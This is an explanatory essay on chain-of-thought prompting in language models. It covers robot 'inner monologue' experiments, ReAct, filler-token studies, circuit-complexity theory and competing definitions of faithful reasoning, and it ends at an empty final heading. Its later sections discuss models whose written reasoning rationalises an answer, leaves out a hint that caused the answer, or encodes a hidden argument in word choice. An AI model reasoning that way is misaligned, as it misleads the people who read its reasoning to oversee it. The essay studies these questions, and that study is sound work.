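Some feedback comes from a success detector, which reports whether the last action worked. A scene description lists the objects in view, or the parts of the goal that the robot has achieved so far. The model can also generate a question, such as which drink the person would like, and in these experiments a person always answered.

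#### Blocks and fruit on a table

One test used InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and a robot arm with a camera. The arm had to either add a third block to a stack of two or sort fruit from bottles. Huang and colleagues added random errors to the arm's movements so that some actions would fail. They ran each task ten times with each kind of feedback.

| Task | List of objects at the start only | Objects, updated | Success or failure | Both |
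|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the stack | 20% | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Sort fruit from bottles | 20% | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| Average | 20% | 45% | 40% | 90% |

The two kinds of feedback correct different mistakes. When the model got only an initial list of objects, its plan left out anything the camera couldn't see at that moment, such as an object hidden behind another. Updating the list fixed this, but the arm still didn't retry failed grasps. With success reports alone, it could retry them but still missed the hidden objects. Twenty runs per column is a small sample, but a rise from 4 successes to 18 is too large to attribute to luck.

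#### An office kitchen

The other real-world test used a wheeled robot in an office kitchen, with PaLM as the planner. Huang and colleagues compared their method with SayCan, an earlier system for the same robot. SayCan chooses each skill by multiplying the probability the language model assigns to it by an estimate of whether the robot can carry it out from where it is. It gives the model no feedback on whether an action worked.

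In some runs, people deliberately made the robot's actions fail. The table shows how often it completed the instruction, over 120 evaluations.

| Tasks | SayCan | With success reports | With success reports and objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling objects | 50.0% | 62.5% | 75.0% |
| Handling objects and moving around | 50.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers | 83.3% | 83.3% | 100.0% |
| Handling objects, disturbed | 12.5% | 25.0% | 33.3% |
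| Handling objects and moving around, disturbed | 0.0% | 25.0% | 75.0% |
| Drawers, disturbed | 0.0% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| All | 30.8% | 48.7% | 60.4% |

Each row is based on few runs, so differences between individual cells aren't very reliable, but the broad pattern is clear enough. SayCan did reasonably well without disturbances, and feedback helped somewhat. When disturbances were added, SayCan almost always failed because it received no signal to try again.

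The success reports behind the rise from 30.8% to 48.7% came automatically from a trained image classifier. The further rise to 60.4% needed a person to watch the kitchen and supply information about objects.

### New information or better reasoning?

On the real tabletop, InstructGPT was the planner in every column. Only the text it received about the world changed, so the 70-point gain came from new information. The model could not have worked out by reasoning alone that the gripper had missed.

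The model still had to use the information, and it could do so in ways that the examples in its prompt didn't cover. In one demonstration, it was told to put any two blocks in a purple bowl, but the researchers had made the purple block too heavy to lift. After the hint "the purple block is too heavy", the model proposed finding a lighter one. It also switched tasks when a person changed the goal halfway through, and stopped when told "please stop". Huang and colleagues say this behaviour was inconsistent. The main experiments also don't include a simple program that repeats any failed action, which might have matched part of the gain from success reports.

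A simulated version of the tabletop tests the model's own reasoning more directly. Across eight tasks, each run 50 times, success averaged 38% when the model knew only which objects were present, 43% when it also got success reports, and 51% when it got descriptions of its progress towards the goal instead of success reports. In this last version, the model also wrote out some reasoning, including a statement of its current goal. Huang and colleagues found that this made the model's idea of the goal more consistent with what the robot had achieved. But because the written reasoning and the progress descriptions were added together, we can't tell from the averages how much each contributed.

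The simulation does show what the language model contributed apart from any monologue. Huang and colleagues also trained a network called CLIPort directly on four of the tasks. With an outside signal for when to stop, CLIPort beat the best version of Inner Monologue on three of them, but it scored zero on the four tasks it hadn't trained on. The language model, given only a list of objects, scored between 20% and 62% on three of those four, because it could already interpret instructions such as "put the blocks in their matching bowls".

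Errors in the feedback could also cause mistakes. If the detector wrongly reported a failure, the robot repeated an action it had already completed, and if it wrongly reported a success, the planner continued as if the action had worked. Sometimes the planner ignored correct feedback and proposed actions with objects that weren't there, so a line that a human can read in the log may have no effect on what the model writes next.

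### ReAct and current agents

ReAct, which Yao and colleagues also introduced in 2022, prompts the model with examples that alternate between a thought, an action such as a search, and an observation, which is the text the action returns. In a thought, the model might write which fact is still missing or why the last search didn't help. The robot's log, by contrast, consists mostly of actions and feedback. ReAct's format also makes it easier to separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of information, because a researcher can remove the thoughts, keep the actions and observations, and measure how much worse the model does.

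The same loop soon became a way to build general-purpose agents. *Thinking Out Loud, or Talking in Your Head?* (2023), an essay from the think tank FAI, traces AutoGPT, an early agent built on GPT-4, to the idea of asking a model to think step by step and reflect on its next actions. Today's coding agents use a computer in place of Huang and colleagues' robot. The model writes a command, the computer runs it, and the output is added to the text from which the model continues. A failed test in that output serves the same purpose as the success detector's report that a robot's action failed.

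Anyone who reads such a log to find out why an agent did something needs to distinguish the computer's output from the model's explanations. An error message accurately records what the computer returned, whatever happened inside the model, but the model's explanation of its next command is text it generated, which may or may not be faithful.

### Private notes before a reply

In 2020 a GPT-3 user called blixt reported, in a post listed in Branwen's directory, that having the model add its own "internal monologue" in parentheses helped. Zhou, Pang and colleagues (2023) built a chatbot on much the same idea in *Think Before You Speak*. They complained that ChatGPT behaved like a search tool. When asked for a good film, it named one immediately, whereas a person would first ask what kind of film the other person likes.

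They had one model play two roles. In the thinking role it decides whether the moment calls for a particular communication skill, and notes the reason in square brackets. In the speaking role it writes the reply. The user sees only the reply. The prompt explains when to use each skill and gives an example conversation, with the notes included. There are five skills:

- changing the topic, when the model would otherwise refuse to answer or doesn't know the subject
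- asking questions, when a request is ambiguous or the user wants a recommendation
- steering the conversation towards a subject chosen in advance
- showing empathy, by responding to what users say about themselves
- summarising, once a conversation contains a lot of information

In the film example, the first note is to ask about genre in order to make a better recommendation, and the reply then asks about genre. When the user chooses romantic comedies, the second note is to check whether the user has already seen the film, and the reply suggests one and asks if they have seen it.

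To test the method, Zhou and colleagues put together 789 openings and conversations, most of which ChatGPT drafted and graduate students corrected. The model then played both itself and the user for at least four rounds of chat. Four graduate students rated 30 of these chats for each method. They scored the replies from 1 to 3 for how human they seemed, and 0 or 1 for whether the model had used the skill appropriately and achieved its purpose. Vicuna, in the table, is an openly available chat model.

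| Prompt | ChatGPT, human-like | ChatGPT, skill | Vicuna, human-like | Vicuna, skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.64 | 0.18 | 1.32 | 0.05 |
| Chain of thought | 1.71 | 0.18 | 1.22 | 0.05 |
| Chain of thought and skills | 2.25 | 0.70 | 2.18 | 0.71 |
| Skills and inner monologue | 2.65 | 0.93 | 2.43 | 0.73 |

Asking for a chain of thought by itself had almost no effect, which fits Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps help mainly with mathematics and logic. Telling the model about the skills produced most of the improvement in its use of them. For ChatGPT, this raised the score from 0.18 to 0.70, and adding the private notes raised it to 0.93. For Vicuna, the notes added only 0.02. The notes had a larger effect on how human the replies seemed, adding 0.40 for ChatGPT and 0.25 for Vicuna.

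Unlike the ratings, one of Zhou and colleagues' measures got worse with the notes. They counted the rounds in each chat, on the assumption that an interested user keeps talking. With the notes, the average fell from 4.39 rounds to 4.04 for ChatGPT and from 5.33 to 4.41 for Vicuna. The same language model also played the user, so the count may be a poor measure of real people's interest. But the same doubt applies to the ratings, because the students were judging one side of a conversation that the model had held with itself.

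The layout of the notes matters for faithfulness because each one names a skill, such as "proactive questioning", before giving the reason for choosing it. A language model writes from left to right, so the reason can still shape the reply, but it can't have influenced the choice it is supposed to explain. If the reason came first, it could influence the choice, though the order alone wouldn't prove that it did.

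### How far the comparison with inner speech goes

Both papers draw on psychology. Huang and colleagues cite Lev Vygotsky, among others, for the view that language helps people reason. Zhou and colleagues point to research on pauses in speech, during which people process what they have in memory and prepare what to say next.

The comparison with human self-talk is a fairly good guide to writing prompts. People talk themselves through a task to remember the goal, notice problems and decide what to try next. A model can use text for the same purposes, and depends on it more because only the text carries over from one forward pass to the next. The robot experiments show that such a log can be very useful.

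The word "inner" is more misleading. Many of the lines in the robot's monologue came from an image classifier or a person in the kitchen. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the model's notes are private only because the software doesn't display them. The model produces them one token at a time, just as it produces its replies, and nothing in the method makes them more likely to reflect its actual reasoning. The AI Dungeon players were reading lines generated for Holo, a clever wolf-girl, and an explanation of multiplication that suits her character needn't describe how the network found the digits.

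According to FAI's essay, some people have no inner monologue, yet they evidently still think. So even if a model's written words closely resembled inner speech, they might not be the whole of its reasoning or an accurate account of it. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, said in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) that writing out a chain of thought improves reasoning models' answers, but that the text isn't necessarily faithful to what goes on inside the model.

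## Why does writing out steps improve answers?

Mitchell says the written text may not match what goes on inside the model, so it isn't obvious why writing it should improve the answer. Researchers have offered several explanations, and more than one can be true at once. Writing may split a hard problem into easier ones, let the network do more computation in sequence, or link facts that rarely appeared together in training. It may also steer the model towards a kind of text in which correct answers are common, or just give it more tokens to compute with, whatever those tokens are. These explanations have different consequences for faithfulness, because only some require the model to use the content of its steps.

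### Easier steps

*NN Inner Monologue* offers a simple calculation. Suppose that a problem takes $n$ steps, that the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and that a single error makes the final answer wrong. The probability of a correct answer is then

$$P = p^n$$

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves 59% of five-step problems, because 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. At 99% per step, it solves 95%. Branwen argues that each written step is an easier task than the whole problem, so writing out steps raises the model's accuracy per step, and even a small rise lets it solve many more problems. He guesses that direct answering might need a model more than ten times larger to improve as much. At 60% per step, a model solves only 8% of five-step problems, which may also explain why small models gained so little from written steps.

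The formula assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one step doesn't make a mistake in another more likely. This assumption fails when several errors have the same cause. For example, a model might misread one problem in ten, get all five steps of that problem wrong, and make no other mistakes. Each step would still be right 90% of the time, but the model would solve 90% of the problems instead of the 59% the formula predicts. More than half of the GSM8K errors that Wang, Xu and colleagues examined were misunderstandings of the problem, which smaller steps don't help much with.

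The formula also assumes that no later step repairs an earlier one. That was roughly true of GPT-3's short solutions, but *Think Less, Locally* (2026) describes the text of today's reasoning models as a mixture of hypotheses, calculations, revisions and verifications. If checking fixes half of the errors, each step's accuracy rises from 90% to 95%, and a five-step solution succeeds 77% of the time. Repair matters much more in long reasoning, because without it a thousand steps at 99% each would succeed about once in 23,000 attempts.

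This argument is incomplete, though, because the formula also applies to direct answering. A network that does five operations inside a single forward pass can make an error in any of them too. The formula gives writing an advantage only if writing makes each operation more reliable. Sprague and colleagues' finding that written steps help mainly with carrying out a plan suggests that it does. But the formula doesn't explain why an operation should be easier when written out than when done inside the network.

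### More computation in sequence

One reason is that a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. An operation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so a long enough chain of dependent operations won't fit in one pass. Writing down intermediate results lets the model continue the chain in later passes.

Researchers have made this idea precise with the theory of circuits. A circuit is a set of simple gates, such as AND and OR, that feed into one another. Its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output, so it measures how many operations must happen one after another. Three classes of problem matter here:

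- TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve, however long the input. The number of gates may grow polynomially, which means no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A gate may take any number of inputs, and some gates output the majority value.
- NC¹ allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input's length, but each gate takes at most two inputs.
- P contains everything that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

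Every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹, and every problem in NC¹ is also in P. Most experts believe each class is larger than the one before, but no one has proved this.

Language models such as GPT-3 are transformers, networks in which each position in the text can draw on information from earlier positions. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results about transformers that answer without writing out steps place them inside TC⁰, a class of problems solvable with many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence.

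#### What the theorems establish

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, studied two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. They used arithmetic modulo a prime so that every number was a single token. They assumed that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, and that the network stores its internal numbers with about log *n* bits of precision, where *n* is the input length. They proved that for any fixed depth, and any width that grows only polynomially with *n*, there is a length at which no transformer of that size can solve all the problems directly.

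With written steps, a small transformer is enough. Feng and colleagues showed how to set the parameters of a five-layer network so that it rewrites an expression one operation at a time, as in

$$(2+3)\times 4-6 \;\rightarrow\; 5\times 4-6 \;\rightarrow\; 20-6 \;\rightarrow\; 14$$

Each line of a written solution depends on the one before, so the effective depth of the computation is proportional to the solution's length. The network doesn't have to be wider to handle a longer expression.

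*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how many steps a transformer needs for different kinds of problem.

| Number of written steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | At most, problems that need only about log *n* bits of memory |
| About *n* | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can solve by reading the input once, and possibly more |
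| Polynomial in *n* | Exactly the problems in P |

They found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic number of steps would help, so a few extra words are not enough in theory. Their positive results also assume an idealised transformer that spreads its attention evenly over the positions it selects, doesn't let a position attend to itself, and normalises its internal values slightly more flexibly than usual.

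Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, proved that a transformer that writes *T* steps can compute anything that a circuit with *T* gates can. For each gate, the network looks up the values of the two gates that feed into it, applies AND, OR or NOT, and writes the result as one token. Li and colleagues assumed that the network stores its internal numbers with a fixed precision, which is closer to practice, and they allowed a different network for each input length. Without written steps, such a transformer can't tell whether a long string contains an odd or even number of 1s.

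They also trained small transformers on a longer task related to the shuffled-objects task that Kojima and colleagues had given GPT-3. The model is given a series of rearrangements of five objects and must work out the combined result. The models learned the task well with written steps, but without them accuracy was mostly around 20%, the same as guessing.

These models had an advantage, because their training data contained all the intermediate results. Li and colleagues therefore trained other models to predict the same results without feeding those results back in as input. Those models didn't learn to solve the task well. So the improvement came from feeding the results back in, and the extra information in training was not enough by itself.

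#### Why this doesn't explain GPT-3's mistake

The theorems show what a transformer could do with the right parameters, which Feng, Li and their colleagues chose by hand. Training may not find such parameters. Feng and colleagues add that their analysis doesn't cover how a prompt gets a model to write steps, or how well a model generalises from the solutions it has seen.

Their own experiments suggest that training can work. Three-layer transformers trained on written solutions were nearly perfect on all four tasks tested, while models with up to five layers usually failed when trained to answer directly. A three-layer model trained on expressions with up to 15 operations also did well on expressions with 16 to 18. But these models were trained on a million worked solutions to a single type of problem, which is very different from learning to reason from ordinary text.

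The impossibility results have a different weakness. They show that a fixed-depth network fails once the input is long enough, but the juggler problem is short. Its two halvings should fit easily within GPT-3's 96 layers. GPT-3 probably answered wrongly because it hadn't learned to do both in a row within those layers.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) brought the theory closer to real models. It defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any fixed-depth circuit can reach on it. The paper proves that replacing a model's written reasoning with text that doesn't depend on the reasoning's content, such as dots, keeps the model's accuracy at or below that ceiling. This holds for every transformer, however it was trained, because the answer then comes from a fixed number of passes.

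Erasing the reasoning of open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters lowered their accuracy on MATH-500 and AIME problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. This doesn't prove that the problems need so much sequential computation, because nobody knows the ceiling for these competition problems, and erasing the reasoning often erases the answer too. When He and colleagues kept only the first part of the reasoning, the remaining accuracy depended on how often that part already stated the answer. Shuffling the sentences didn't lower accuracy, which also suggests that the final pass mostly picks out a result already stated in the reasoning.

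### Facts that rarely appear together

Sequential computation is a natural explanation for why writing out steps helps with arithmetic, but some questions are hard because they combine facts from different places. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example of asking a model trained on Wikipedia about the climate of France's capital. The page on France names the capital, and the page on Paris describes its climate, but few pages discuss France's capital and its climate together. If the model first writes that the capital is Paris, it can use two associations that it has learned well.

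The same reasoning applies to probabilities. Suppose that a model has often seen *A* with *B*, and *B* with *C*, but never *A* with *C*. If *A* affects *C* only through *B*, then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_B P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

Suppose *B* is true in 90% of cases where *A* is true, and *C* is true in 80% of cases where *B* is true and 10% of cases where *B* is false. Then *C* is true in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of cases where *A* is true. If *B* is true in half of all cases, the overall rate of *C* is 45%. A model that can't connect *A* with *C* will tend to answer 45%, while a model that first generates a value for *B* can get close to 73%.

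To test this, Prystawski and colleagues built artificial worlds of 100 yes-or-no variables, some of which directly influenced others. They trained a small transformer from scratch on a million samples from each of ten worlds. Each sample showed only one variable and others close to it in the network of influences. In each world, the researchers also picked 25 pairs of strongly related variables and never showed both variables of a pair in the same sample. They then gave the model the value of one variable in a pair and had it estimate the probability of the other.

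The model's estimates were much better when it first generated values for intermediate variables. It did about as well when it chose these variables itself as when the researchers supplied the ideal ones. Values for irrelevant variables didn't help, so the benefit came from the content of the steps, not the extra tokens.

The benefit of intermediate steps also depended on the training data. They gave no substantial advantage when each sample showed almost all of the variables. They also helped little when samples grouped variables that had little influence on each other, because the model then had no reliable links to chain together. Direct estimates were already almost perfect for related pairs that had appeared together in training.

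Combining local samples with written-out steps also reduced the amount of training needed. A model trained this way became very accurate after about 120 million tokens. A model trained on samples that each contained nearly everything, including the test pairs, needed more than three times as much training to match that accuracy when estimating the probabilities directly.

This explanation fits StrategyQA, one of the few commonsense datasets on which Sprague and colleagues found consistent gains. Texts about Aristotle rarely mention laptops, but a model can write down when he lived and when laptops appeared, then compare the dates. The same explanation may also explain why steps add so little on most other commonsense questions, if the relevant facts already appear together in the training text.

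This explanation is harder to apply to arithmetic, and Prystawski and colleagues acknowledge that the worlds in their study are much simpler than those people reason about. A real model also has to select useful intermediate steps. *Chain of Thought Still Thinks Fast* (2024), which reviews several accounts of why written steps help, cites evidence that models explore few alternatives and drift towards answers they were already likely to give.

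### The right kind of text

A different view is that a prompt mainly determines what kind of text the model produces. Li and colleagues' training experiments don't test this, but putting bad reasoning in the worked examples of a few-shot prompt does. If the model learns how to reason from those examples, its answers should get worse, perhaps worse than with examples that contain no reasoning at all.

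*Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2022) tested this by rewriting every worked example in the prompt so that its reasoning was invalid. The rewrites changed both the wording and the intermediate items that connect the question to the answer, leaving almost no valid reasoning for the model to copy. Prompts with these invalid examples still produced much of the gain from written steps.

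Later models gave a similar result. *Can ChatGPT Defend its Belief in Truth?* (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on GSM8K with the same invalid examples. ChatGPT solved 79.2% of the problems and GPT-4 solved 89.5%, almost the same as with valid examples. The researchers concluded that the examples mostly set the format of the output.

This experiment is good evidence about what the prompt contributes. It helps explain how eight worked solutions, or the phrase "Let's think step by step", can bring out an ability the model already has. But the invalid reasoning was in the examples, and the steps the model wrote for the new question could still be valid. So the experiment doesn't show that the model can do without valid steps of its own.

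*CoT is Not True Reasoning, It Is Just a Tight Constraint* (2025) argues that a request for steps constrains the model to imitate the form of reasoning it saw in training, and that the gains come from this imitation. If so, a model should be unreliable on unfamiliar problems and able to produce fallacies in the same convincing style. The argument is theoretical, and imitation can still involve useful computation, since a model that accurately imitates long addition also gets the sum right. Another difficulty for this view is that R1-Zero became much better at competition mathematics through training in which no reward depended on whether its reasoning resembled a human solution.

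### Extra tokens, whatever they are

Written steps also give the model more positions at which to compute. To test whether the extra positions alone improve answers, researchers replace the steps with filler tokens, such as a row of dots, which carry no information about the problem.

Early tests found that filler tokens didn't help. In 2022, Wei and colleagues had a model write dots in place of its steps, and it did no better than when it answered directly. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2. Li and colleagues think their theory explains Wei's finding, because a dot doesn't carry an intermediate result back to the input.

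#### Training a model to use dots

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) that dots can help after suitable training. They trained a small transformer, with 34 million parameters, on a task called 3SUM. The model gets a list of short digit strings and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries and counting 10 as 0. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, for example, the last three strings qualify, since 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both make 10.

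On lists of 12 three-digit strings, a model that answered immediately reached 66% accuracy, close to chance, even though it trained for five times as many rounds as a model that received a row of dots before answering. The model with the dots reached 100%. On a second task, counting matching pairs, accuracy was 78.7% without extra tokens, 93.6% with filler tokens and 95.1% with written steps.

The dots help because 3SUM splits into many small sums that don't depend on each other. In the solution that Pfau and colleagues describe, the network adds one pair of strings at each dot and, in the next layer, checks whether a third string completes the triple. The position that produces the answer then only checks whether any dot succeeded. Because the network processes all the dots in parallel, they make the computation wider but no deeper, and a transformer with polynomially many of them stays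 inside TC⁰.

To teach the model this method, Pfau and colleagues had to mix the dot examples with written solutions that listed the sums of pairs in a fixed order. When they trained it on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71%. When the written solutions were more like human ones, with later steps depending on earlier results, the model almost never learned to use the dots. Most reasoning in ordinary text also has steps that depend on earlier ones, so Pfau and colleagues thought that the language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

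#### Newer models do it without special training

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, found that many newer models do benefit. He gave them 907 competition problems, most of them fairly easy, and required them to answer immediately with a number. In one condition, the prompt stated the question five times. In another, the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

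| Model | Question once | Question five times | Counting to 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.2 | 51.2 | 51.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 46.9 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 31.6 | 35.8 | 32.7 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.2 | 29.8 | 30.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.0 | 31.0 | 29.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 20.9 | 20.3 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4 | 16.6 | 16.5 | 16.9 |

Opus 4.5 gained more on generated arithmetic problems, rising from 46.8% to 58.7% with filler and to 59.8% with ten copies of the question. On the same problems, Gemini 3 Pro fell from 53.2% to 31.8% with filler but rose to 68.3% when the question was repeated.

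Greenblatt tested whether filler tokens help only because a longer prompt signals that the answer matters, and found that the tokens themselves made the difference. Opus 4.5 scored 45.8% when the prompt promised filler tokens but didn't include them, almost the same as without filler. It scored 51.1% when the prompt included the filler numbers but called them distractors.

Repeating the question may help for another reason. A transformer reads from left to right, so it processes the first sentence of a problem without access to the last. When it reads a second copy, it has access to the whole problem from the first sentence on. This would explain why repetition worked better than filler for some of the weaker models, though Greenblatt's experiments don't test this explanation.

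Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains on problems they designed around known intermediate values. On small systems of equations, filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and that of Kimi K2, another open model, from 18% to 36%. On questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", DeepSeek V3 improved from 54% to 72%. Gains were much smaller when the model had to add two recalled facts, where DeepSeek V3 improved from 21% to 24%. Filler placed before the question didn't help, as one would expect if the model uses the extra positions to work on the problem.

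These systems of equations must be solved in order because each value depends on the last. Dots can help here without contradicting the theory, which only limits what they can do as problems grow. A short chain of equations fits within the layers of a large model. Brauer and colleagues found the intermediate values in the network's internal state at the filler positions, arranged across its layers in the same order as when the model answered without filler. The dots seem to give an ordinary forward pass more room to compute, making it more likely to finish a calculation it could already attempt.

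On the competition problems Greenblatt tested, most of the benefit of written reasoning depended on what the model wrote, not on the extra tokens. Opus 4.5 solved 90.6% of the problems when it could write up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning, 45 points more than when it answered directly. Filler tokens raised accuracy by about 6 points. Longer filler didn't close the gap, and accuracy was 50.2% when the count went up to 3,000.

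### What the explanations predict about faithfulness

If someone changes 8 golf balls to 6 in GPT-3's solution to the juggler problem, and the model reads that number back and halves it, its answer should change from 4 to 3. The first three explanations all predict this because each requires the answer to depend on at least one written step. Easier sub-steps help only if the model uses their results, computation in sequence needs those results as input, and changing a link disrupts a chain of associations.

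That still falls short of faithfulness. A model could halve the written 8 and also be influenced by something it never mentions, such as a hint in the prompt. The steps might also carry information in a form that a reader would misunderstand. He and colleagues point out that their theorems don't require the reasoning to be faithful or readable, only that the model can use the content of the text.

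If the steps work by setting a style, the prediction is less definite. The model would need text that looks like a careful solution, but it might give the same answer when one of the numbers is wrong. If the steps help only by providing more tokens, the edit should make no difference, because a row of dots would have helped as much. The written reasoning could then be plausible even though the network computed its answer in a way the text doesn't show.

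Which prediction holds probably depends on the problem as much as on the model. Opus 4.5 could answer about 45% of Greenblatt's problems without writing any steps. If it writes a solution to one of those, it may not need the steps, so their usefulness can't show that they are faithful. If it can solve a problem by writing steps but not with filler or an immediate answer, something in the text must contribute to the answer.

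## What would make written reasoning faithful?

Even when a model needs its written steps to solve a problem, the steps may misrepresent how it reached the answer. Researchers disagree about what an accurate account must include, so the same text can count as faithful under one definition but not another. A result about faithfulness is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

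### Faithful, plausible and correct

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguished two qualities of explanations that researchers had often confused. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction. They illustrate the danger of confusing the two with a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasons that had no part in the prediction.

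An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would trust the better-looking explanations and so make better decisions, even though the highlighted words had nothing to do with the answers.

Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Suppose a model has to find the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 cm and 12 cm. The hypotenuse is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. If the model miscalculates the hypotenuse as 16, writes 16, and adds up the sides to get 33, its written reasoning is faithful but wrong. If it instead remembers the answer 30 and then writes out the textbook solution, the text is correct and plausible but unfaithful.

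Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of tests of faithfulness because people can't tell whether an explanation matches a model's process unless they already understand that process. Their ratings measure plausibility instead. For example, when Wei and colleagues checked whether a model's reasoning was sound, they learned about the quality of the text but very little about its faithfulness.

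### Four requirements

The triangle comes from Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They don't ask written reasoning to record every internal operation. It has to give a correct, simplified account of the causes that mattered, and they split this into four requirements:

- **Causal relevance.** Each step should make a difference to the answer. If someone could replace a step with its opposite and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant. In one of their examples, a model writes that the hypotenuse is 16, then adds 13 to the other two sides without comment. It gets the right perimeter, but not from the 16.
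- **Causal dependence.** The conclusion should rest on the reasons in the text. Suppose that the prompt contains the false hint "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model writes the usual steps, copies the hint into the last one, and answers 32. Its lines about the Pythagorean theorem are correct, but they aren't why it answered 32.
- **Completeness.** The text should disclose every critical cause of the conclusion. The model that answered 32 never mentioned the hint, and the model that switched from 16 to 13 never mentioned where the 13 came from.
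- **Soundness.** The steps should meet the standards of good reasoning, such as logic or, in a legal case, the law. Adding 5, 12 and 13 to get 32 fails this requirement.

The requirements overlap, since the planted hint violates three of them at once. Causal relevance is also harder to establish than the definition suggests. A model may have memorized that 5, 12 and 13 form a right triangle, as many people have. If it still answers 30 after someone deletes the calculation of the hypotenuse, it may never have used the calculation, or it may have used it the first time and relied on memory once it was gone. Barez and colleagues describe this kind of redundancy but count the deleted step as irrelevant in both cases.

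### Are all four necessary?

Soundness doesn't seem to belong on the list. The model that writes 16 and answers 33 reasons badly, but its text shows exactly where it went wrong. Barez and colleagues accept that soundness is "not a strict requirement", because a model can reason incorrectly. Yet they also call the four requirements jointly necessary, which would make an accurate record of a mistake unfaithful. They want models to reason well and in a form people can follow. That is a sensible aim, but faithfulness depends only on how accurately the text records the reasoning. Unsound steps are still useful evidence, since an unexplained jump from 16 to 13 shows that the text has left something out.

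Completeness is harder to settle. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation is an approximation and therefore loses information, so it will always depart from the model's real process on some inputs. They call strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn". A single counterexample refutes perfect faithfulness, and they expect researchers to keep finding counterexamples without learning much. They would rather measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model and task, or for a particular group of inputs.

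Barez and colleagues require only the critical causes. This makes completeness more achievable, but someone must decide which causes are critical. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, a reply to an earlier version of Barez and colleagues' paper, that a text which omits a cause is incomplete but not necessarily unfaithful. A network computes many things in parallel, so turning them into a single line of text requires compression. They consider the text detailed enough in practice if an outside observer could use it to reproduce the model's prediction.

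The triangle example shows a problem with that standard. An observer who reads "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" can predict that the model will answer 32, so the text has enough detail even though it omits the hint that caused the error. Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that a text can meet the standard without mentioning the hint. Whether to call such a text incomplete or unfaithful is partly a choice of words, but a reader loses far more when it omits the decisive cause than when it omits one of many minor ones.

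*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper about making language models more consistent, defines a faithful self-description as one that agrees with the model's behaviour on related inputs. This definition avoids the question of how much the description should include. If a model says it used the Pythagorean theorem to find a triangle's perimeter of 30, for example, it should also answer 36 for a right triangle with legs of 9 and 12. Researchers can check this without looking inside the network. But a model that had memorised both answers would also pass, so agreement across a few inputs can't establish which method the model used.

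### Computation and rationalisation

Another approach starts from the role the text plays. *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Damianou and colleagues, 2025), drawing on work by Emmons and colleagues from the same year, distinguishes chain of thought as computation from chain of thought as rationalisation. In the first case, the model uses the steps to produce its answer, whereas in the second, the steps only justify an answer it has already reached.

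To find cases where a model uses its written steps to compute the answer, researchers choose problems that are hard for the model and check whether damaging the steps changes its answer. Li and colleagues caution that this check only makes it less likely that the steps are pure rationalisation. The model may still rely partly on processes that it doesn't write down.

In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist considers a question so easy that the model works out the answer in its first forward pass. The written steps and the final answer may then both report that earlier computation. Deleting the steps wouldn't change the answer, yet they could still describe the computation accurately. Such steps would be faithful under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition but not under Barez and colleagues', which requires the steps to affect the answer.

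Conversely, a model might write an argument from one premise while its choice of words encodes a hidden argument from another, which it then uses to reach the answer. The answer would depend on the text, but a reader would misunderstand the reasoning. So dependence on the text is neither necessary nor sufficient for the text to reflect the real process. Researchers test for dependence anyway because they can measure it. As nostalgebraist points out, a direct test of faithfulness would require knowing how the model reached its conclusion, and nobody knows that in full.

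### Should people rely on written reasoning?

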